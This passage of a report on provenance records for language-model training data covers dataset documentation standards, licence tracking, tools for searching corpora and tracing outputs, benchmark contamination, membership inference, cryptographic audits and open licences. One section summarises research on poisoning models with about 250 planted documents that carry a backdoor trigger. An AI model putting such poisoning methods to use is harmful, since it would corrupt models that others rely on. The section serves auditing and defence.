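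| SPDX 3.0 Dataset profile | Dataset as one package | Yes | One declared, one concluded | Originator and collection process | Build and release times | Companies that keep bills of materials |
| Data Provenance Standards | Whole dataset | Yes, with the metadata generator | Legal rights | Source and lineage | Generation date | Companies that exchange data, such as IBM |

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has the strictest rule. In 2024 it only recommended a Croissant file for new datasets. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that the file must now include responsible-AI metadata as well. Authors must state the dataset's limitations, biases, personal information, uses and social impact, whether it contains synthetic data, which datasets it derives from, and how they collected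 and processed it. Leaving these out can lead to rejection. One of the required fields, `rai:hasSyntheticData`, is not in version 1.0 of the extension, which dates from 2024.

### How completely do creators fill them in?

In 2024, Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions. MLCommons (2026) reports 700,000, and the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit that helped write version 1.1, counts more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. These figures are weak evidence of how much creators have documented, because the platforms generate the files automatically. According to the conference's hosting guidelines, the platforms fill in only the core fields, and authors must add the responsible-AI information themselves.

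In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first appeared in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four platforms. They looked for each item on a list based largely on *Datasheets for Datasets*. Very few datasets had more than half of the listed information.

| Information on the page | All 100 | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
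|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and terms of use | 79 | 12 | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| How the creators obtained the data | 53 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| Cleaning and other processing | 39 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Period of collection | 19 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the creators advise against | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to older versions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rondina and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the platforms' metadata forms. When a form had a field for a fact, nearly every page included it, and otherwise the fact was usually missing. For example, all 50 datasets sampled from OpenML and UCI had a licence. A required field is thus probably more effective than a recommended template, although creators might fill it in incorrectly. The study recorded only whether information was present and did not look at papers published elsewhere. Hugging Face has also grown almost tenfold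 since the team collected its sample.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026), a study of software that writes documentation automatically, suggests a similar pattern. It found that dataset cards were fuller than model cards, mainly because they covered structure and collection well, but privacy, legal matters and limitations remained underrepresented in every type of data.

A good dataset card is also of little use to someone who starts from a model that does not name its datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 98,000 automatically generated bills of materials for models on the site. Only 38,542, or 39.35%, contained dataset information. The share was 64.93% for models that cited a paper and 35.35% for the others.

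### Which documents carry which terms?

Even a complete and accurate dataset description may not be enough for a user with particular licensing needs. Suppose a publisher wants to use Shoreline but cannot accept share-alike terms. It can drop the wiki pages, because the datasheet gives them all the same share-alike licence. The 40,000 papers are under "various open licences", some of which may also be share-alike. If the records have no licence field, the publisher must check every paper or give up four fifths of the corpus. It also needs the authors' names for attribution, and no dataset-level standard would list them for 40,000 papers.

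The same problem exists in real corpora. Dolma's datasheet says that The Stack, its source of code, has "a variety of permissive licenses", and this one description covers 236 million files. Dolma's own licence covers only the compilation, although Baack and colleagues report that many people take it as a licence for the documents.

A builder could sort the documents into one file per licence and state each file's licence in the Croissant description. This would solve the publisher's first problem with little work, but only until somebody mixed the files to train a model. Danish Dynaword does something similar with a datasheet for each source. Both methods require the builder to know the licence of each document or of a whole source.

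Builders may reply that they often cannot know a document's licence or author. Baack and colleagues describe the search for openly licensed and public domain text as "artisanal" manual work, which may need lawyers in several countries. They cite a New York Public Library estimate that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright. These books have not yet been identified, so the estimate cannot be used to fill in the licence field for individual records. Soldaini and colleagues also write that authorship information is unavailable for the vast majority of Dolma's texts.

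This is a good reason not to demand a confirmed licence for every document in an old collection. It is a weaker reason for new ones, since a builder can save each page's address, date and licence notice while downloading it, with almost no extra work. Such details can sometimes be recovered for older collections too. Dolma's datasheet explains how to use a paper's identifier to look up its metadata in Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of research, and how to find a code file from its name and repository.

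Shoreline's builder could therefore take the licences of the wiki pages and tide reports from the datasheet and focus on the papers. Where a paper's terms remain unclear, the builder can enter `NOASSERTION` in its record, and a cautious user can leave out that paper and keep the other 39,999.

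## What can an auditor learn from provenance records?

An auditor reads Shoreline's provenance records to check what the builder did, while a cautious user reads them to decide which documents to leave out. The auditor may be a regulator, a researcher, a publisher's lawyer or the journalist who wrote the ferry article, and the fields they need depend on their questions.

| Question | Fields needed | Check |
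|---|---|---|
| Is a given work in the corpus? | `text`, `source`, `id`, `url`, list of copies | Search for the address and for several distinctive phrases |
| What share comes from each site, language or period? | `url`, `language`, `created`, `token_count`, training weight | Add up the tokens in each group |
| Did a model's output repeat a training text? | `text`, `url`, `authors`, `license` | Find long shared passages and open their records |
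| Did test questions leak into training? | `text`, `url`, capture date | Search for pieces of each question |
| Did someone plant a group of documents? | `url`, capture date, `source`, contributor | Group the suspicious documents by origin |
| Did the builder really remove something? | `id`, `url`, hash | Compare versions, or match hashes against a list |

### Searching and counting

Reading terabytes of text for every question would take hours, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All the places where "the island ferry" occurs are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them without reading the whole corpus. A full suffix array takes about six times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* stores only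 every 32nd entry and recomputes the others from a compressed form of the text when a search needs them.

Infini-gram mini indexes 46 terabytes of text from The Pile, three Common Crawl crawls from early 2025, and DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus. Building the index took one machine 50 days, and it takes up 20 terabytes. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes less than half a second, and counting a 1,000-byte passage takes up to 25 seconds. The index also covers each document's metadata, so an auditor can search for a newspaper's web address as well as a sentence.

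The tool finds only exact matches, so even a differently shaped apostrophe can hide one. The journalist should therefore search for several short phrases without punctuation, from different parts of the article. A match under another site's address would reveal a copy. If none of the phrases turns up, the article is almost certainly not in the corpus in its original wording, though a translation or paraphrase might be.

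By counting, an auditor can find things that a corpus's builders did not document. *What's In My Big Data?* reports sixteen analyses of ten corpora and finds that about half of the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates.

If the records have a language field, an auditor can estimate the corpus's language mix from a random sample. For example, if 200 of 10,000 sampled records are Danish, the true share of documents is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. Developers rarely publish such figures. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Two releases met the indicator for language composition, and three met the indicator for subject areas. None of the 14 most open releases met the language indicator, although outsiders could compute the figures from their data.

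The tokens in a corpus also differ from the tokens a model sees in training, because developers repeat some sources and use only a sample of others. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, reports a corpus of 100 billion tokens, with roughly 60 billion from general corpora, 25 billion from the filtered web and the rest from specialised sources. It notes that these counts do not represent what the model saw in each training phase. An auditor therefore also needs each source's sampling weight. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises exact accounts for every source. One source is a commercially licensed corpus, so outsiders will be able to see how much of it the model was trained on but not read the texts.

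### Tracing a model's output

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that compares a model's answer with the model's entire training data. It covers AI2's OLMo models, and for the largest of them it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find every passage in the answer that appears word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence and is not part of a longer match.
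2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage, and keep the passages with the lowest products. These are mostly long or contain rare words. The system keeps one passage per 20 tokens of answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

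In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds. The documents were only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, a human expert gave the top document an average score of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. Liu and colleagues then tuned the system using GPT-4o as the judge, which raised GPT-4o's average score for the top five from 1.28 to 1.50.

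In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The system found the same words in the training data, and the user could open a document containing them and see the address of the original page. Without the address, the user would know that somebody had written the sentence but not whether to trust the source.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output or as a citation for it. If thousands of pages contain the sentence about the Space Needle, the model is no more likely to have learned it from the ten on display than from the others. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which an exact search doesn't find. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the output changes. Influence functions, which estimate this effect mathematically,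 require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

Exact matching also fails when a model copies a program but renames the variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar files, then ranks them with Winnowing, a plagiarism-detection method that compares hashes of short runs of characters. The paper tests this on fragments of known files, with some of the frequent words replaced by random strings. In a collection of 100,000 files, the method did as well as Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. This was a small-scale test, since real code corpora have thousands of times as many files.

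A match lets the user look up the original's author and licence in the record, and perhaps find that the licence has conditions. Gurioli and colleagues add that similarity does not prove that the model memorised the file, and that whether the reuse is plagiarism is a separate judgement.

### Leaked test questions

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the questions are in the training data, a model may recall the answers and appear more capable than it is. Xu and colleagues searched four corpora for 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for six benchmarks.

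| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl 2025-05 | Common Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
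| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AIME 2024 could not have leaked into the two older corpora, which end before the exam took place. The 10% reported for the 2025 crawl is three of the exam's 30 questions. For the SQuAD figures, Xu and colleagues searched for the reading passages, not the questions about them. The passages come from Wikipedia, so finding one in a web corpus does not mean that the answers leaked.

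They then had a language model sort the dirty questions. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and another 10.9% appeared without the answer. About 1% were false alarms, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue. Because the search misses reworded and translated questions, the true contamination rates are probably higher.

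Provenance records can help explain why benchmark questions appear in a training corpus. SQuAD's contamination rate jumped from 2.7% to 33% between two crawls only weeks apart, and grouping the matches by web address would show whether a single site was responsible. If a page was captured before the benchmark's release, the question probably came from the web, as some MMLU questions did. Otherwise, the page probably copied the benchmark.

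Builders can also flag in advance which sources benchmarks use, as Enevoldsen and colleagues do in Danish Dynaword. One such source is Nordjyllands News, a collection of newspaper text used to test summarising. A developer can leave it out by filtering on `source`. Islam and Zaman found that none of the 41 releases they checked met the indicator for overlap between training and test data, although some developers had measured the overlap for selected benchmarks.

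### Planted documents

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of documents that teach a model a fault. With a backdoor, the fault appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests miss it. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean data in some settings and used three random seeds for each setting, training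 72 models in total.

One hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 made models of every size write gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor.

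The team put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment does not show how many would pass a builder's quality filters. Such filters could easily catch pages that end in random tokens, though an attacker could write more natural ones. The experiment also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

Statistics about a whole corpus cannot reveal 250 poisoned documents. Provenance records can help trace them, but only after someone has found the trigger. If the records contain only text, the builder can only delete the documents that match the trigger. If they also include addresses and capture dates, the builder may see that most of the documents came from one site in one week, and then inspect that site's other pages for different triggers. In a corpus with outside contributors, contributors' names and contribution dates serve the same purpose. An attacker who spreads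 the documents over unrelated sites leaves no such pattern.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The nonprofit LAION built LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion image links with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because the dataset does not contain the images, someone who controls a linked address can replace the image there. In early 2023, after a study of such poisoning attacks, LAION computed a hash of every image to prevent false samples from entering the dataset.

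The hashes later helped to identify illegal images. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel compared the images with lists of known material, using exact hashes and PhotoDNA, a type of hash that still matches after small edits. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to those already found. These methods found new cases, which outside organisations confirmed. The researchers did not look at the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

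LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It compared its stored hashes with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, then removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live. LAION could do this without opening any of the links only because it had stored hashes as well as addresses.

Anyone with an old copy of the dataset can compare it with the new version and delete the links that are missing from the new one. Publishing a list of the removed links would have been dangerous because it would have led people to the illegal images. LAION avoided this by also removing tens of millions of other links, which makes the illegal ones hard to identify.

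LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But that bound covers only material the organisations already knew about, and Thiel's new cases show that their lists were incomplete in 2023. Exact hash matching also misses resized images, and cleaning the dataset does not change the models already trained on it.

If each record in a text corpus included a hash, an organisation with a confidential list of texts could match it against the corpus without either side showing the other its texts. This would find only exact copies.

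### Membership inference: auditing without records

An outsider who has access to a model but not to its corpus can only study how the model behaves. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested whether a model's responses reveal if a particular record was in its training data, using models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where being in the data reveals something private.

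Language models tend to predict texts they trained on slightly better than similar texts they did not, so the usual test for whether a text was in the training data is how well the model predicts it. But some texts, such as a standard copyright notice, are easy to predict even for a model that did not train on them. The strongest methods therefore train many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles.

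In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attack can tell which texts a model was trained on. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of texts from C4. In most experiments, they used 128 reference models to attack one target model. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

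For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. It rose to about 0.8 for a model trained with ten passes. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that the method most confidently identified as training data had not been used in training.

Even this result overstates how well the method would work for an outsider, because half of the texts in the pool were training data. If one in a hundred of the texts an outsider checked were training data, only about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would be real training texts. Outsiders also cannot train 128 copies of a commercial model, and methods that need less computation often do little better than guessing. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, note that existing methods often mistake other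 texts for training data. They adjust the model's output probabilities to reduce such errors, and report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a better score on membership inference would not satisfy a court, because an accuser has to show that the method would rarely flag a model that was not trained on the text. Measuring that error rate requires versions of the same model trained without the text, which an outsider cannot produce.

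Researchers have tried substitutes. Some test the method on texts written after the model's training data ends, but these differ from older texts in topic and date, so the method may only be detecting their age. Others compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but people quote and discuss the article after publication, so the model may recognise it without having trained on the original. A developer could have excluded the newspaper's ferry article and still trained on the local wiki's copy.

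Zhang and colleagues do accept some forms of proof. The owner can put a random nine-digit number in the article before publishing it. Later, the owner measures how well the model predicts that number compared with the other possible ones. If there are *N* possible numbers and the model never saw the article, the chance that the real one ranks among the best *k* is at most

*k* / *N*

An owner can put a randomly chosen number in a document and later check how highly a model ranks it among all the possible numbers. If there are a billion possible numbers and the model wasn't trained on the document, the chance of the number ranking first is at most one in a billion, and the chance of it ranking in the top thousand is at most one in a million. These odds follow from the random choice, so nobody has to retrain the model to estimate them. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the wording, work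 on the same principle. A third form of proof is getting the model to reproduce a long passage, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

An auditor can prove that a model was trained on a text by finding that it has learned a number the owner planted there, or by extracting the text from the model, but these methods rarely work in practice. The owner must have added the number before publication, the number must survive the document's conversion to plain text, and the model must have learned it. Most texts can't be extracted from the model. Hayes and colleagues examined the 713 texts that their method had correctly identified as training data with the most confidence, and estimated that even the easiest would take over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. A text may have been in the training data even if these tests fail.

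Searching a public corpus is far simpler than testing the model, but the records contain only what the developer chose to publish. Testing the model is more likely to expose a false claim, for instance if the model recites a book that is not in the published corpus.

### Holding developers to their records

Most leading developers publish no provenance records, so only their own staff can check them. Even when records are available, a developer could have left out embarrassing documents. Cryptographers have proposed several ways to make such omissions harder.

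The simplest is a commitment. The developer publishes a short code that depends on the whole corpus but does not reveal the texts. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root. For four documents with hashes h1 to h4, the tree looks like this:

```
h12  = hash(h1, h2)
h34  = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(h12, h34)
```

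To prove that document 3 is in the corpus, the developer gives the auditor h4 and h12. The auditor hashes document 3, combines that hash with h4 and then with h12, and checks that the result matches the published root. For Dolma's 4.4 billion documents, such a proof needs at most 33 hashes, about a kilobyte. If the developer later changes, adds or deletes a document, the corpus's root will no longer match the published one.

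Publishing the root of a Merkle tree of the document list before training would stop a developer from quietly removing a book from the list after a lawsuit begins. But the tree would be just as valid if the developer had left the book out from the start, and the root does not prove that the model was trained on that corpus.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that connect the hashes of the datasets, code and settings to the exact model file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would also log who approved each source and any exceptions to the rules. Signatures prove who made a claim and which model it concerns. They also make it harder for the developer to deny or change the claim later, but they don't prove that it is true.

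*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an auditor could check a developer's claim about what a model was trained on. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the code and the copies of the model saved during training. Hashes of the data determine the order in which the model sees the documents, so the developer cannot choose a convenient order afterwards. A model predicts documents best just after training on them, so if the developer's account is true, each saved copy should do especially well on the documents that came just before it. The auditor can also repeat suspicious parts of the training and compare the results.

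One experiment tried out tests of a developer's claimed training history on a 124-million-parameter model, with copies saved at 18 points during training. The tests would need about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments that were retrained. They exposed a false history made by joining two training runs, and could detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the documents in a segment. They could not detect secretly added documents, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining the affected segment did reveal the additions, even when they made up only 5% of its data.

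Five per cent of one segment is about 0.3% of the whole run, while the 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model were 0.00016% of its training data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors or copyright violations, which may involve very few documents. An auditor who repeated a training step using exact arithmetic of the kind Donaghy and colleagues use would detect any documents added in that step, but would have to choose the right step. If the developer added documents in one step out of 10,000 and the auditor repeated 100 steps at random, the chance of catching it would be 1%.

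A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits cryptographically to the corpus and the model and proves that training on that corpus produced the model. An auditor could then ask how many documents came from a particular newspaper's web address and get an answer with its own proof.

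Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that takes just under a second to prove one training step on 64 examples for a network of 10 million parameters. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 1,300 times as many parameters, and leading models are larger still.

Even a complete proof would cover only the computation, not the accuracy of the metadata. If a builder had wrongly recorded the ferry article as CC BY, the developer could still prove that the model was trained only on documents labelled with open licences. An auditor would have to check the newspaper's page to find the mistake.

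## Which licences allow a corpus to be redistributed?

Permission to train a model on a text is different from permission to redistribute it. A company that downloads an article to train a model makes a copy that nobody outside the company receives, whereas a builder who puts the article in a public corpus gives the full text to everyone who downloads the corpus.

Copyright law sometimes allows a company to copy works without a licence. According to Baack and colleagues, the European Union and Japan permit this under certain restrictions. The law is less clear in the United States, where developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. The EU exception covers making copies for analysis but not publishing them, and fair use is harder to argue for someone who gives away whole works. Rights holders have used this weakness to have datasets taken down. Kandpal and colleagues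 mention takedowns of The Pile under the DMCA, a US law under which hosting sites remove material after a complaint. Langlais and colleagues also mention takedowns of Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used, and the MATH benchmark.

In its guide to AI training, Creative Commons explains that the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms take effect only when somebody shares the work or an adaptation publicly. A company that keeps CC BY papers on its own disks doesn't have to credit them, but the builder of a public corpus has to credit every one. The non-commercial restriction is broader and applies to any use that needs copyright permission, including private training.

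For most texts, the conditions for redistribution are stricter than those for training. No-derivatives licences are the main exception. They let anyone pass on unchanged copies, but Creative Commons advises developers who want to follow such a licence not to train on the text. Biderman treats releasing the trained model as a separate question that the data's licence does not settle.

### The Open Definition

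Most builders of open corpora use the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation, to decide which licences are acceptable. The foundation adapted it from a similar definition for open-source software. According to the Open Definition's *History*, version 1.0 dates from July 2006 and version 2.1 from November 2015.

A licence conforms to the Open Definition if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, without a fee. It must also let users take out any part of the work and use it separately, as a developer does when filtering a corpus. Users must be free to distribute the work beside other works without the licence restricting those others, so a builder can put a share-alike wiki page next to a code file under the MIT licence. According to a comment in version 1.1 of the definition, share-alike licences pass this test because their terms apply only if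 the whole forms a single work.

The definition also limits the conditions a licence may impose. A licence may require people to credit contributors, as long as this is not onerous. It may also require them to mark changed versions, keep copyright notices or release later versions under the same or a similar licence. A few technical conditions are also acceptable, such as a ban on copy protection, but any other condition disqualifies the licence.

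The work itself must be machine-readable and in an open format. The Open Knowledge Foundation tightened this rule in version 2.1 of its Open Definition, which requires the format to be free of restrictions and fully processable by at least one free program. JSONL meets these requirements, but a scanned book with no text layer does not.

Kandpal and colleagues adopted version 2.1 of the Open Definition for the Common Pile, but in practice their rules were narrower. For software, they relied on a list from the Blue Oak Council, a group that reviews permissive licences. They also left out five of the 661 Python design documents because they were under the little-used Open Publication License.

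KL3M's builders wrote their own protocol. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, describe three tests, which they apply in order:

1. Was the document free of copyright when somebody created it, like a US federal regulation?
2. Has it entered the public domain since?
3. If not, does its licence grant "sufficiently unencumbered" rights?

For the last test, they ask whether the licence allows commercial use and adaptations, whether it has a share-alike condition, whether they can realistically give the required credit, and whether the terms forbid scraping or machine learning. Only CC0 always passes. They accept CC BY only when a single institution must be credited, and reject the other Creative Commons tools.

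### The licence families

The table compares the main licences. The conditions are those that apply when somebody passes on a copy.

| Licence family | What it permits | Conditions | Do open corpora accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain and CC0 | Any use | None | Yes |
| CC BY | Sharing and adapting for any purpose | Credit, a link to the licence and a note of changes | Common Pile and Common Corpus: yes. KL3M: only with a single body to credit |
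| CC BY-SA | Sharing and adapting for any purpose | As for CC BY, and adapted versions need the same or a compatible licence | Common Pile and Common Corpus: yes. KL3M: no |
| Permissive software licences (MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 and others on the Blue Oak list) | Using, changing and sharing code, even in closed products | Keep the copyright notice and licence text; Apache also requires a note of changes | Common Pile and Common Corpus: yes |
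| Copyleft software licences (GPL) | Using, changing and sharing code for any purpose | Programs built from the code need the same licence, with their source code | Conforms to the Open Definition, but all three corpora leave it out |
| GFDL, a licence for software manuals that Wikipedia once used | Copying and changing for any purpose | Keep notices, licence text and history; same licence for adapted versions | Common Pile: yes, for some textbooks. KL3M: no |
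| ODC-BY | Using and sharing a database | Credit to the database's maker | Only as a collection licence |
| Government licences (UK Open Government and Open Parliament Licences, EU reuse decision) | Reuse for almost any purpose | Credit to the public body | Common Pile and KL3M: yes |
| Creative Commons non-commercial | Sharing without commercial gain; adapting, unless the licence is also no-derivatives | Credit; no commercial use | No |
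| Creative Commons no-derivatives | Sharing unchanged copies | Credit; no sharing of adapted versions | No |
| Behavioural-use licences (RAIL) | Most uses | A list of forbidden uses, which later users must accept too | No |
| Custom terms | Varies | Varies | Usually no, but builders decide case by case |

A builder could publish a no-derivatives text unchanged, and version 4.0 of these licences also allows a change of file format. But cutting repeated passages or merging documents could produce an adaptation that the builder may not share, and users would face the same problem with their own edits.

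Behavioural-use licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or medical advice. Baack and colleagues count about 40,000 software and model repositories and about 8,000 Hugging Face datasets with RAIL licences. Supporters want to prevent harmful uses, but these licences do not meet the Open Definition, which requires permission for any purpose. They would also make it harder to combine sources, since a developer who used 50 might have to obey 50 different lists of forbidden uses.

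Government licences with similar names can have different terms. The UK's Open Justice Licence, which covers court judgments, restricts computational analysis, but the Open Government Licence does not. Bommarito and colleagues write that both do, yet they include British legislation in KL3M and call the Open Government Licence compatible with CC BY. A corpus builder who recorded both as "UK government licence" would lose the distinction.

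KL3M's rules are also looser than the Common Pile's in that they allow company reports from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. The companies never put these reports under an open licence, so Bommarito and colleagues rely instead on the disclosure rules in securities law and on EDGAR's own terms.

### Collection licences and component licences

A person who selects and arranges documents may acquire rights in the arrangement, and EU law gives database makers a separate right. A collection licence covers only these rights, and each document keeps its own component licence. The Open Data Commons Attribution licence (ODC-BY) is common for web corpora, including Dolma and FineWeb. Someone who downloads FineWeb has Hugging Face's permission to reuse its selection of pages, but not the page authors' permission to reuse the pages themselves. Biderman considers three of Dolma's four main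 components proprietary.

Biderman also groups ODC-BY with licences that restrict relicensing, such as CC BY-SA, although ODC-BY requires only attribution. Open Data Commons' share-alike licence is ODbL.

According to Biderman, every book in Harvard's Institutional Books is in the public domain, but the collection comes under restricted terms, so it did not qualify for the Common Pile. Such terms work as a contract with the person who accepts them, but they do not restore copyright in the books. Someone who scans the same edition in another library can publish the text freely.

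Baack and colleagues advise against putting restrictive terms on public domain works, and recommend terms of use only if there is a clear way to enforce them. However, libraries may not be free to choose their terms. Many public domain books exist in digital form only because Google scanned them, and Baack and colleagues note that organisations often have to sign agreements limiting what they do with such copies.

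Project Gutenberg's terms are easier to satisfy because most of them apply only when its name is used. Anyone who removes the name and the licence text from a public domain book may use the rest without restriction. The Common Pile strips Gutenberg's headers and footers during processing.

A restrictive collection licence can also conflict with the licences of the documents. Creative Commons licences forbid anyone who shares a work from adding terms that limit what recipients may do with it. A builder who released 40,000 CC BY papers "for research only" would therefore breach the licence of every paper. The safest collection licence is a permissive one, such as CC0 or CC BY, with a note that it covers the compilation and that each record has its own licence.

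### Three tiers of openness

Baack and colleagues sort datasets into three tiers, and each tier adds something to the one below it.

| Tier | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough information to rebuild a similar dataset | mC4, a multilingual version of C4 |
| 2 | The same information and the files | The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb |
| 3 | The information, the files and open licences for the collection and its documents | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

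A tier 1 builder does not distribute the texts, so every user must copy them again and find a legal basis for doing so. Pages also disappear, so two users who follow the same recipe a year apart will get different corpora. In tier 2, anyone can download the files, but only until a rights holder objects, as happened with The Pile. If a corpus's original host disappears, users have permission to share their copies on another site only in tier 3.

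The tiers describe what a builder intended. Common Corpus would at least partly drop out of tier 3 if enough of its licence labels proved wrong. Institutional Books does not fit the tiers well because its texts are free of copyright but the copies come with restrictions.

### Share-alike text

Wikipedia is the most important source that KL3M leaves out because of a share-alike licence.

Bommarito and colleagues object that Wikipedia's contributors keep the copyright in what they write. A popular article can have hundreds of owners, any of whom could bring a claim, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, cannot change the terms on their behalf. Bommarito and colleagues also read the share-alike condition as requiring developers to release models trained on such text under the same terms, which would rule out most commercial licences.

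When asked how a developer should comply with the licence, the Wikimedia Foundation said that a general notice to customers would not be enough, because the notice has to reach everyone the developer shares the content with. It added that many companies that train language models may be breaking the letter or the spirit of the licence.

These are serious concerns for a company that sells a model, but they apply much less to a corpus. A corpus builder passes on the Wikipedia article itself and can include its URL, licence and credit in the record, so everyone who receives the text also receives the notice the Foundation wants. The number of copyright owners matters only if the builder breaks the terms, and the 30-day rule in version 4.0 leaves time to fix a mistake.

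The Common Pile's position is therefore sound for redistribution, provided that cautious users can filter out the share-alike records. Excluding those records from the start can make a corpus much smaller. Kandpal and colleagues put KL3M at 3 terabytes, compared with 7.6 for the Common Pile, and attribute the difference to this exclusion.

### Copyleft code

Anyone who distributes a program built from GPL code must release that program under the GPL, with its source code. Biderman classes both the GPL and CC BY-SA as open. But the Blue Oak list contains only permissive licences, and Langlais and colleagues also kept only permissively licensed code for Common Corpus. Both corpora include prose under share-alike terms but exclude software under such terms.

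The GPL allows a corpus of GPL files to be redistributed. Because the files are already source code, the corpus builder would mainly have to keep the notices, include the licence text and mark changed files. A distributor may also put GPL programs alongside unrelated works without applying the GPL to those works.

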